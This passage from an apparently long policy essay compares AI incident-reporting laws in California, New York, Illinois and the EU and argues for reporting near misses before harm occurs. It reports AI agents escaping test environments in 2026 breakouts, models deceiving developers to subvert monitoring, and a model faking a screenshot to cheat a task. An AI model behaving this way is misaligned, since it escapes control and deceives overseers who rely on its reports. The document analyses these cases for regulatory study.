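# Why catastrophic AI risk may require reporting triggers that precede realized harm

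## What makes an AI incident reportable under current law

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority, or submitting a record to a shared database, when an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where operators have reported accidents and close calls for decades so that others can learn from them. In AI, volunteers began the practice by collecting cases in public databases. Legislatures have recently required it of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes reporting duties.

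Each of these laws contains a reporting trigger, a condition that obliges a company to report. Most current triggers are harm-based, so nobody has to report until a death, an injury, damage or some other listed harm has occurred. A company can meet a pre-harm trigger before any harm occurs. This difference matters a great deal if the first serious AI failure could kill many people or cause irreversible harm. It would matter less if AI accidents were always small and frequent, since each report would help prevent the next accident.

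### The parts of a duty to report

A reporting duty specifies who must report, to whom, on what trigger, by what deadline, and with what content. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) specifies all five. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, the duty applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The trigger is a "critical safety incident," which the developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model.

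A weakness in one part of a reporting rule can make the other parts ineffective. A one-hour deadline achieves nothing if no real event ever meets the trigger, and a wide trigger does little good if the reports contain only a date and a sentence.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, breaks reporting systems down further into seven dimensions, including the policy goal, enforcement and what happens after a report arrives. Another is the "level of risk materialization," or how close a danger has come to causing actual harm. Legislators must choose the level that triggers a report, and a hypothetical example shows the options.

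Suppose a company tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) inside a sealed computing environment that has a flaw. The flaw is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. If an agent finds the flaw and tries to use it, but an unrelated firewall stops it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not because of a safeguard, an intervention or luck. If another agent gets through and steals passwords from an outside company, that is a precursor event, because it completes part of a causal path to a worse accident. It may also have already cost somebody money. If the agent then uses the passwords to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient dies, every law on the subject recognizes that kind of harm. An earlier reporting trigger gives the authorities more time, but makes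 it harder to know whether the event would have led to anything worse.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has supplied a common vocabulary for this scale. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, cut it in two. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

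- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard has the same wording, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to such harm. The OECD's term is therefore broader than the everyday one and covers both the flaw in the seal and the blocked escape, since Perset and Aranda expressly count near misses as hazards. The password theft would probably already count as an incident, because they treat financial losses to organizations as harm to property. Their next level above an ordinary incident is a serious incident, which involves a death or comparable damage, followed by a disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A "serious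 hazard" is anything that could plausibly lead to either of these.

These definitions are not binding. Perset and Aranda left each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address, and jurisdictions have chosen differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public repository, accepts "near harm" events, while recent regulation tends toward narrower categories based on harm. They also note that mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

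### California's four categories

California's SB 53 was signed on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An event is a critical safety incident under the law if it fits any of four categories. Two of these depend on the term "catastrophic risk," which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. That incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did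 it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

**Theft of or tampering with model weights.** Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. Under this category, a company must report unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration (copying the weights out) to California only if it "results in death or bodily injury." The company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its most dangerous model but had not used it yet. It also would not have to report that a gang had used stolen weights to empty bank accounts, because financial loss is not bodily injury.

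**Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.** On the natural reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses has materialized once casualties or losses on that scale have occurred. The act could also be read to cover smaller harm from the kind of event that could have grown that large, and it does not settle which reading is correct. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read it as requiring harm at the full threshold in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI. Under either reading, a report is required only after harm has occurred.

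**Loss of control** is reportable only if it causes "death or bodily injury." The act does not define the term, which leaves some doubt about what else the category requires. If an agent escaped its test environment, copied itself to rented servers and ran there for a month without hurting anyone, its developer would not have to report it under this category.

**Deception of the developer.** This category requires no harm, so SB 53 does contain one pre-harm trigger. A developer must report when all of the following are true at once:

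- a frontier model used deceptive techniques against its own developer
- it did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior
- the manner in which it happened "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Each condition excludes some cases. A model that deceives a customer rather than its developer falls outside the category, as does one that leaves its test environment through an unsecured exit without deception. Evaluations designed to elicit deception are exempt because the state doesn't need a report each time such a test works. The exemption is harder to apply when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation of something else, such as hacking skill.

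The condition about risk is the hardest to meet. Beyond evidence that the model lied, the episode has to show that an event on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion has become materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena applied the category to one of the 2026 agent breakouts, in which AI agents left their permitted environment and acted on outside systems without authorization. They concluded that the developer arguably had no duty to report, and they also considered this condition the most difficult to satisfy. They object that the duty to report depends on facts a developer often cannot know until someone investigates, such as whether the model was being deceptive or whether risk to the public has risen, even though the purpose of a report is to get that information.

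That objection is a strong one, though some filter on risk seems necessary. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If developers had to report every such trick against their monitoring, the Office of Emergency Services would soon receive a great many trivial reports. But a law can exclude trivial incidents without requiring a developer to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

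SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not add a second pre-harm trigger. A developer that learns of an "imminent risk" that such an incident will kill or badly hurt someone must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within a day. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone has already died or been injured, so in those cases the deadline can only help prevent further harm. An escaped agent that is about to cause its first injury does not trigger the deadline unless the deception category covers it.

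The state does receive some information earlier. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. Because this duty follows a schedule, it does not require developers to report a near miss when it happens. It also covers only assessments that exist, so a company can reduce what it must report by doing fewer of them.

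### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's four categories almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the Illinois law's provisions, including incident reporting, take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, and Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits take effect a year later.

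New York and Illinois both shortened California's 15 days to 72 hours and kept the 24-hour rule. They also changed when the period starts, which in California is upon "discovering" the incident. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test. This is an improvement because a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding, but it doesn't change the stage at which the duty begins. If a thief takes a model's weights in March and somebody is hurt in June, the 72 hours start in June.

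Reports in New York go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Illinois developers must notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

The three laws differ more in how easily a state can revise the trigger. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend updates, but the required review does not include "critical safety incident." Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's reporting agency also lacks the broad rulemaking power that New York gave its new office. New York's office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would facilitate safety and transparency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats this as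 authority to impose new requirements. It is unclear whether that authority extends to near misses. The statute's examples are fairly modest, such as information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of safety frameworks, but they are explicitly only examples.

### The European Union's serious incidents

The EU AI Act takes a different route to a similar place. It has one definition, in Article 3(49), and two reporting duties that rely on it. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

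- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Sidhu and colleagues read this as a definition based on realized harm that excludes near misses. The item on infrastructure is a particular problem for anyone concerned about irreversible harm, meaning harm that nobody can undo or compensate for afterward. On its face, the item covers only disruptions that engineers cannot reverse, so a disruption they barely manage to reverse is not reportable under it.

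Article 73 applies the definition to high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring or lending. Providers must report to national authorities within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The European Commission expected this duty to begin in August 2026, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law will apply from August 2, 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 73 will presumably have little to apply to before these dates, even if it formally takes effect earlier.

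Article 55 matters more for catastrophic risk because it covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, it has required their providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission. The Omnibus has also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office will receive serious incident reports under its expanded powers.

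Article 55 does not specify how many days companies have to report an incident. Those deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. The Commission then published a separate reporting template for these models on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

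act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the resulting timetable. Three of its deadlines match Article 73, at 2, 10 and 15 days. The addition is a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including exfiltration of model weights." Article 3(49) has no such item. A generous reading makes a theft of weights reportable in Europe within five days even if nobody has come to harm, which would go well past anything in the American statutes. On a strict reading, a voluntary code cannot enlarge the Act's definition, and the five days apply only when a breach also leads to one of the listed harms. Companies that follow the Code will probably report such thefts anyway, but the strict reading fits the text of the Act better.

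Under this timetable, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough to start the ten-day reporting period, even if the cause is unconfirmed, but no report is due while it is still uncertain whether anyone will die.

The Code covers near misses only as information within a report on a serious incident. A provider reporting such an incident must include any connected patterns from its monitoring, which may include data on near misses. Because logs are easy to overwrite or lose, the provider must also keep track of relevant information before any serious incident occurs, but it only has to send that information when it reports one. China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, likewise define a reportable incident by harm to systems, data or society, so they don't cover near misses.

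### Requiring harm and requiring a great deal of it

People who find these laws too narrow tend to make two complaints together, that the triggers require too much harm and that they require the harm to have already happened. Arnold and Llerena, for example, call the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion exceptionally high and add that governments would surely want the information before mass harm occurs. The table shows separately how much harm each trigger requires and whether that harm must have already happened.

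| Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | How much harm? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: theft of or tampering with weights | Yes | One bodily injury |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: catastrophic risk materialized | Yes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, on the natural reading |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: loss of control | Yes | One bodily injury |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: deception of the developer | No | None yet, but a materially higher risk of harm on the catastrophic scale |
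| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes | One death, one infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or other serious harm |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | Disputable | No amount given |
| OECD: AI hazard (not a law) | No | Any listed harm, if plausible |

The European definition requires harm, but a single death or one breach of the law on fundamental rights is enough. California's SB 53 has a deception category that requires no harm but covers only conduct that points toward a catastrophe. Its category for materialized catastrophic risk requires both harm and catastrophic risk. SB 53 also covers much smaller harms, including a broken arm if a model outside its developer's control caused it. This is easy to miss because the law's most widely quoted figures come from the category for materialized catastrophic risk.

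The two complaints also call for different amendments. If California cut its catastrophic threshold to one injury or $1 million, it would receive more reports, but all of them would concern losses that had already occurred. It could instead keep the threshold and also require reports of events that came close to reaching it. This would produce fewer reports than the lower threshold, but some would arrive in time to prevent the loss. Lowering the threshold would not cover stolen weights that nobody has yet used, because they have not caused any harm so far.

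## Why a duty tied to harm may start too late

A duty to report only after harm occurs may start too late, as with stolen model weights. A report filed after the first injury can still help the police, but by then the thief may have sold copies that nobody can retrieve.

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI failures may be catastrophic or irreversible.
2. The first serious AI failure may be one of these.
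3. A report is useful mainly for what people can still do after it arrives.
4. So a harm-based duty may deliver its first report when people can do little with it.

The claim that a duty tied to harm may start too late is easy to accept but rather weak. If the first harm to trigger a report could be a catastrophe, then the first report could come too late, but legislators choosing a trigger need some idea of how likely this is. They also need to know how much people could still do at that point, because a report can still be useful in some ways even after a very bad accident.

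### Whether AI failures could be catastrophic or irreversible

SB 53 already bases several duties on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. The law drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, though they noted that experts disagree about the probability.

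The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, the work of 96 experts, described clear evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. The evidence was growing but still unclear for AI-enabled hacking, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, which are the likelier sources of a catastrophe. In 2025, some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought that harm to society as a whole could come within months.

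People were still arguing about catastrophic AI risk in September 2026. An Associated Press article, which The New Indian Express published as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026), sorted doomsday scenarios into two broad kinds. In one, a self-improving superintelligence controls people, and in the other the danger comes from how somebody uses AI. Eight days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported that a United Nations panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. The same article cited a research engineer who had recently left Google DeepMind and thought it might already be "too late to avoid" AI eradicating humanity.

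The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurement settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because no observation today will reveal whether the war happens.

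This is consistent with the first premise, which claims only that such failures may happen. If anything, it favors early reports. Astronomers resolved their uncertainty about YR4 by observing it years before any possible impact, and reports of what AI systems do when nobody has been harmed would be useful in the same way.

Whether an event is catastrophic is also separate from whether it can be reversed. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would pass SB 53's threshold, but companies could restore their systems and insurers could pay. A theft of model weights might hurt nobody for years, yet it is irreversible from the first day. An early report might not recover the weights, but it would give possible victims time to prepare.

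### Where trial and error fails

The classic reason for not waiting for harm comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called those that are both global and terminal "existential". Such a risk would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence as one possible cause.

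Bostrom wrote of these risks, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from the experience. That can't work if nobody survives the first error, or if the survivors can never recover from it. He concluded that people have to foresee new kinds of threats, take decisive preventive action and bear its moral and economic costs. He also doubted that existing institutions and instincts would help much, since they grew out of experience with other dangers and nobody has witnessed an existential disaster.

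The argument is convincing for the risks it covers, but those are far worse than many events that SB 53 would count as catastrophic. Bostrom names Chernobyl and Bhopal, a reactor accident and a chemical leak, among the disasters that shaped people's attitudes to risk through trial and error. If an AI accident killed 60 people, which is enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53, investigators could still study it and help prevent another, though only after those people had died. After human extinction, nobody would be left to file a report. Anyone who cites Bostrom against harm-based triggers therefore needs to say which kind of event they mean.

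Earlier triggers also fall short of the foresight Bostrom asked for. A near miss is an error that everybody survives and can study. Reporting near misses therefore extends trial and error to dangers that might otherwise allow no second trial, but a danger that arrives without a near miss still has to be foreseen.

Bostrom and his critics differ more sharply over how to act when the true risk is unknown. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because people must act on their best current estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI catastrophe have no solid basis. Insurers can price car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases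 nor known rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting an activity over anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than restricting it over demonstrated harm.

Both objections are about restrictions, such as a ban on releasing a model. A company that has to report an event to an agency is still free to continue its work. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems and adverse event reporting among the policies that would help however AI develops. Adverse event reporting could still begin only after harm occurs, but an early warning system needs information from before that point.

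### What a report can still do after a catastrophe

Incident reports serve emergency response, learning and accountability, and a catastrophe damages these purposes to different degrees.

A reporting duty that begins only after harm weakens emergency response most. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* (2025), which explained SB 53 shortly before it became law, describes reports as a way for governments to intervene before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes." A report triggered by harm can serve that purpose if the harm comes in stages. Suppose an agent outside its developer's control injures one person on Monday and would injure thousands by Friday. SB 53 would help in that case, because one bodily injury is enough to trigger a report and imminent danger must be reported within 24 hours. If the thousands are injured first, the report can help only with rescue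 and containment, since the developer may know where the agent is still running, which passwords it holds and how to shut it down.

A duty triggered by harm is better suited to learning. Bommasani and colleagues expect reports to reveal harms that regulators had not thought to list in advance, and weaknesses that several companies' systems share. Those findings would still be useful after nearly any catastrophe that SB 53 covers, because there would be later accidents to prevent. But regulators would learn the first lesson only after a catastrophe had happened.

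In the same study, Bommasani and colleagues make a good argument for starting with harm. They recommend that a new reporting system begin with narrow criteria and a tightly defined set of harms, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields have sometimes made important reports hard to find. The agency would then adjust the criteria after reviewing the reports it receives. This is sensible for frequent accidents, but when accidents are rare, the agency may have nothing to review until the catastrophe itself, and it can't tell from a lack of reports whether the technology is safe or the trigger is set too high. Bommasani and colleagues do urge agencies to keep looking for gaps in their information, which would help if an agency treated the lack of reports as a reason to investigate. They also argue that policy should not wait for observed harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon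 would do without watching one explode.

Of the purposes of reporting, accountability suffers least when the duty begins only after harm. As long as courts and the company still exist, prosecutors can bring charges and victims can sue. But they hardly need an AI reporting law to do so, because an accident that killed dozens of people would lead to an investigation anyway. The reporting law's own penalty adds little. According to the Center for AI Safety, the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic.

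Arnold and Llerena go further, arguing that if companies have to report only massive damage or loss of life, the law gives the government and the public no new information. This is largely right, but a late report can still reveal the cause. Everyone would know that a poison had killed 60 people, but perhaps only the developer could tell from its logs that a model had helped to make it. Investigators need to know the cause to learn from the event and to hold anyone responsible.

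The reports that SB 53 requires contain too little detail to supply much beyond that. Arnold and Llerena list questions left open after one of the 2026 agent breakouts that a date and a short summary would probably not answer. They ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the prompts gave the models, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. After a catastrophe, investigators would first ask about earlier incidents, and the answer could be a list of near misses that no law had required the company to report.

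The third premise is therefore true but proves less than it seems to. People can act on a report only after it arrives, and they can still do a fair amount after a survivable catastrophe. But they can no longer prevent that catastrophe, and with risks on this scale, prevention is most of the benefit of a reporting duty.

### A model of which event comes first

A simple model shows how much the trigger could matter. Suppose catastrophes occur at an average rate of *k* a year, lesser serious harms at rate *a*, and precursor events at rate *r*, counting only those that companies would have to report. Assume the rates are constant and the three kinds of event occur independently.

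If companies have to report only catastrophic harm, no report will precede the first catastrophe. If they also have to report lesser harms, a report will precede it only if a lesser harm happens first. When catastrophes occur at rate *k* and lesser harms at rate *a*, the chance that a catastrophe happens before any report is *k*/(*k* + *a*). A pre-harm duty also covers precursors, which occur at rate *r*, so it lowers that chance to *k*/(*k* + *a* + *r*).

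The table assumes one catastrophe every 20 years on average (*k* = 0.05) and one reported precursor a year (*r* = 1). Only the rate of lesser harms changes between the columns.

| What companies must report | *a* = 0.05 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any serious harm | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Any serious harm, and precursors | 4.5% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

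*Chance that no report precedes the first catastrophe*

If lesser harms are as rare as catastrophes, a harm-based duty gives no warning half the time. Also requiring reports of precursors reduces this to about one time in 22, and cuts the average wait for the first report of any kind from ten years to about eleven months. If lesser harms are a hundred times as common as catastrophes, the harm-based duty almost always gives some warning, and precursors add very little. The dispute over whether smaller harms come first is therefore about how common they are relative to catastrophes, which is the ratio of *a* to *k*.

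A duty tied to harm can still provide warning of a catastrophe if its threshold is low enough. In the middle column, where lesser harms are ten times as common as catastrophes, lowering the harm threshold cuts the chance of no warning from 100% to about 9%, and adding precursors then cuts it by roughly another six percentage points. The lower threshold helps only if the law counts those lesser harms, since *a* includes only the harms that companies must report. A $10 million theft by an escaped agent, for example, adds nothing to *a* in California.

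The table counts a report as a warning even if it arrives the day before a catastrophe. If an agency needs a year to act, the chance of having no report in time, using the rates in the first column, becomes about 52% under the harm-based duty and about 9% under the pre-harm duty. Just over half of that 9% is the chance that the catastrophe happens within the first year, when no trigger could have given a year's notice.

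Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If catastrophes usually develop from precursors, the model understates the value of reporting precursors, because one would come before nearly every catastrophe. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at hiding what they do, companies would detect fewer precursors just as the risk rose, and the model overstates the value of reporting. The assumption of constant rates is also doubtful. The International Scientific Report, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, warns that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible for a society that had waited for stronger evidence. In the model, such a leap would be a jump in *k* before many reports had come in.

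None of these rates is an estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about ungrounded probabilities applies to all of them. But whatever the rates, if catastrophes are possible and companies report any precursors, the chance of having no warning goes down, though how much is open to argument.

### The reply that smaller harms come first

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best reasons to think that *a* is much larger than *k*. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organizations do not give a system consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical settings. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They see this as a basic feature of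 how organizations adopt technology. A system that behaved well only until it had gained power would be harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

Self-driving cars fit their account well. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety outcomes and lost its license. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. The accidents happened one at a time, and observers could trace them to a product. The technology also had to develop in public. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that developers of such products have to learn from failures in real-world conditions, and that people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime. If AI in general develops this way, a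 reporting duty with a low harm threshold will capture minor injuries and losses, which will give regulators plenty of notice.

Events in 2026 gave this view some support. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, pointed to what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behavior became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small.

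The episodes that Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a warning are good evidence that trouble can appear early, but not for a harm-based trigger, because what appeared early was behavior. A law that waits for serious harm would miss them. To catch them, a harm threshold would have to be low enough to count a modest loss to one company, which would make it differ little from a pre-harm trigger. It would still miss an agent that tried the same thing but was stopped by a firewall. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests a similar difficulty. Its researchers expect humans to lose control of AI the way Hemingway's character went bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." A harm-based trigger would help in that case only if someone suffered a reportable injury during the gradual phase.

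The argument from slow adoption also has gaps that its proponents acknowledge. Slow adoption cannot protect people from risks that arise before a system is adopted, such as during a company's own tests. Kapoor and Narayanan now write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. In their essay on extraordinary intervention, they note that an attacker can misuse AI to cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt the technology. Someone who wants to release a pathogen has no reason to begin with a small release that regulators might notice.

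The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" hold back its development. If the group is right, there would be little time to learn from small accidents.

Even where smaller harms come first, they lead to a report only if someone recognizes that AI caused them, however low the reporting threshold is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that recognizing the harm a technology causes is fairly easy with cars and extremely hard with social media, where researchers still disagree about the harm. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

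The reply therefore succeeds for products that reach the public gradually and fail in obvious ways. For those products, the argument that a duty tied to harm starts too late shows only that the harm threshold should be low. The argument still holds for accidents inside a developer's own tests, deliberate attacks, and stolen weights. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to agreeing about stolen weights. They describe the theft of a proprietary model's weights as a shock that may or may not lead to harm, and they want society to reduce the likelihood that it does.

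## Whether catastrophes are preceded by events that can be seen

A pre-harm trigger gives warning of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe has precursors and somebody notices them. The model above assumed that precursors arrive at a steady rate and that companies report them. Research on industrial accidents suggests that precursors are common, but that people often fail to recognize them or to tell those who could use the information.

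### Disasters that incubate and accidents that surprise

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into disasters and argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that large disasters usually build up over years. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* describes the stages. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions based on them. During an "incubation period," events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the organization's defenses, and the disaster begins. After the rescue, people eventually revise the beliefs that failed.

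Turner gave several reasons why people miss the signs. They hold rigid assumptions, focus on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. In complicated situations, the relevant facts are scattered or hard to pick out from irrelevant ones. Rules go out of date, and people break them without anyone noticing. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. In *Organizational Disasters*, Choo (2008) sorts such failures into blind spots, denial of risk and structural obstacles to information, and argues that problems get worse because nobody acts on the warnings.

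If Turner is right, there is usually something to report long before a disaster. But he describes signs that insiders did not recognize as dangerous, so a law that requires a company to report what it considers dangerous would not cover them.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about warnings. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have accidents no matter how good their conventional safety devices are. In a complex system, two or more small failures can interact in a way that nobody expected and that operators cannot understand while it is happening. If the system is also "tightly coupled," one step follows another with too little slack for anyone to intervene. Each of the small failures may have happened before and looked harmless, but nobody has seen them happen in combination.

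Perrow wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that people could have prevented, while a "substantial minority" came from unexpected interactions. He later attributed the vast majority of disasters to organizational and cultural causes. Nick Pidgeon, who completed the second edition of Turner's book after Turner's death, objected that the concepts of complexity and coupling are hard to apply in practice and probably overlap.

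Perrow also pointed out that accident investigators examine only systems that failed, and not similar ones that didn't. This weakens the evidence for Turner's theory more than for his own. Suppose ten factories ignore complaints and let their rules go out of date, and one of them explodes. Investigators will find the ignored complaints and outdated rules there, but nobody will investigate the other nine. Turner's cases therefore support the claim that disasters usually have warning signs, but they don't show how often such signs lead to a disaster. An agency that collected reports of warning signs should expect that most would not be followed by one.

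### The valve at Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve then stuck open and coolant escaped. Although pressure was falling, the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank beneath the valve. The operators apparently relied on that level, which suggested the system had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency cooling pumps.

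About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences. Until the operators closed the backup valve, they and the plant had behaved almost exactly as their counterparts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania would 18 months later, according to the introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan.

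Three Mile Island's second reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On March 28, 1979, its relief valve stuck open too. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators believed the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. Worried that the system was filling with water, the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and much of the core was left without water.

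The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant, and more if not. The containment and cooling systems held almost all of the radioactive iodine. The Commission concluded that if the operators had not interfered with the emergency pumps, the core would not have been damaged, even with a valve stuck open.

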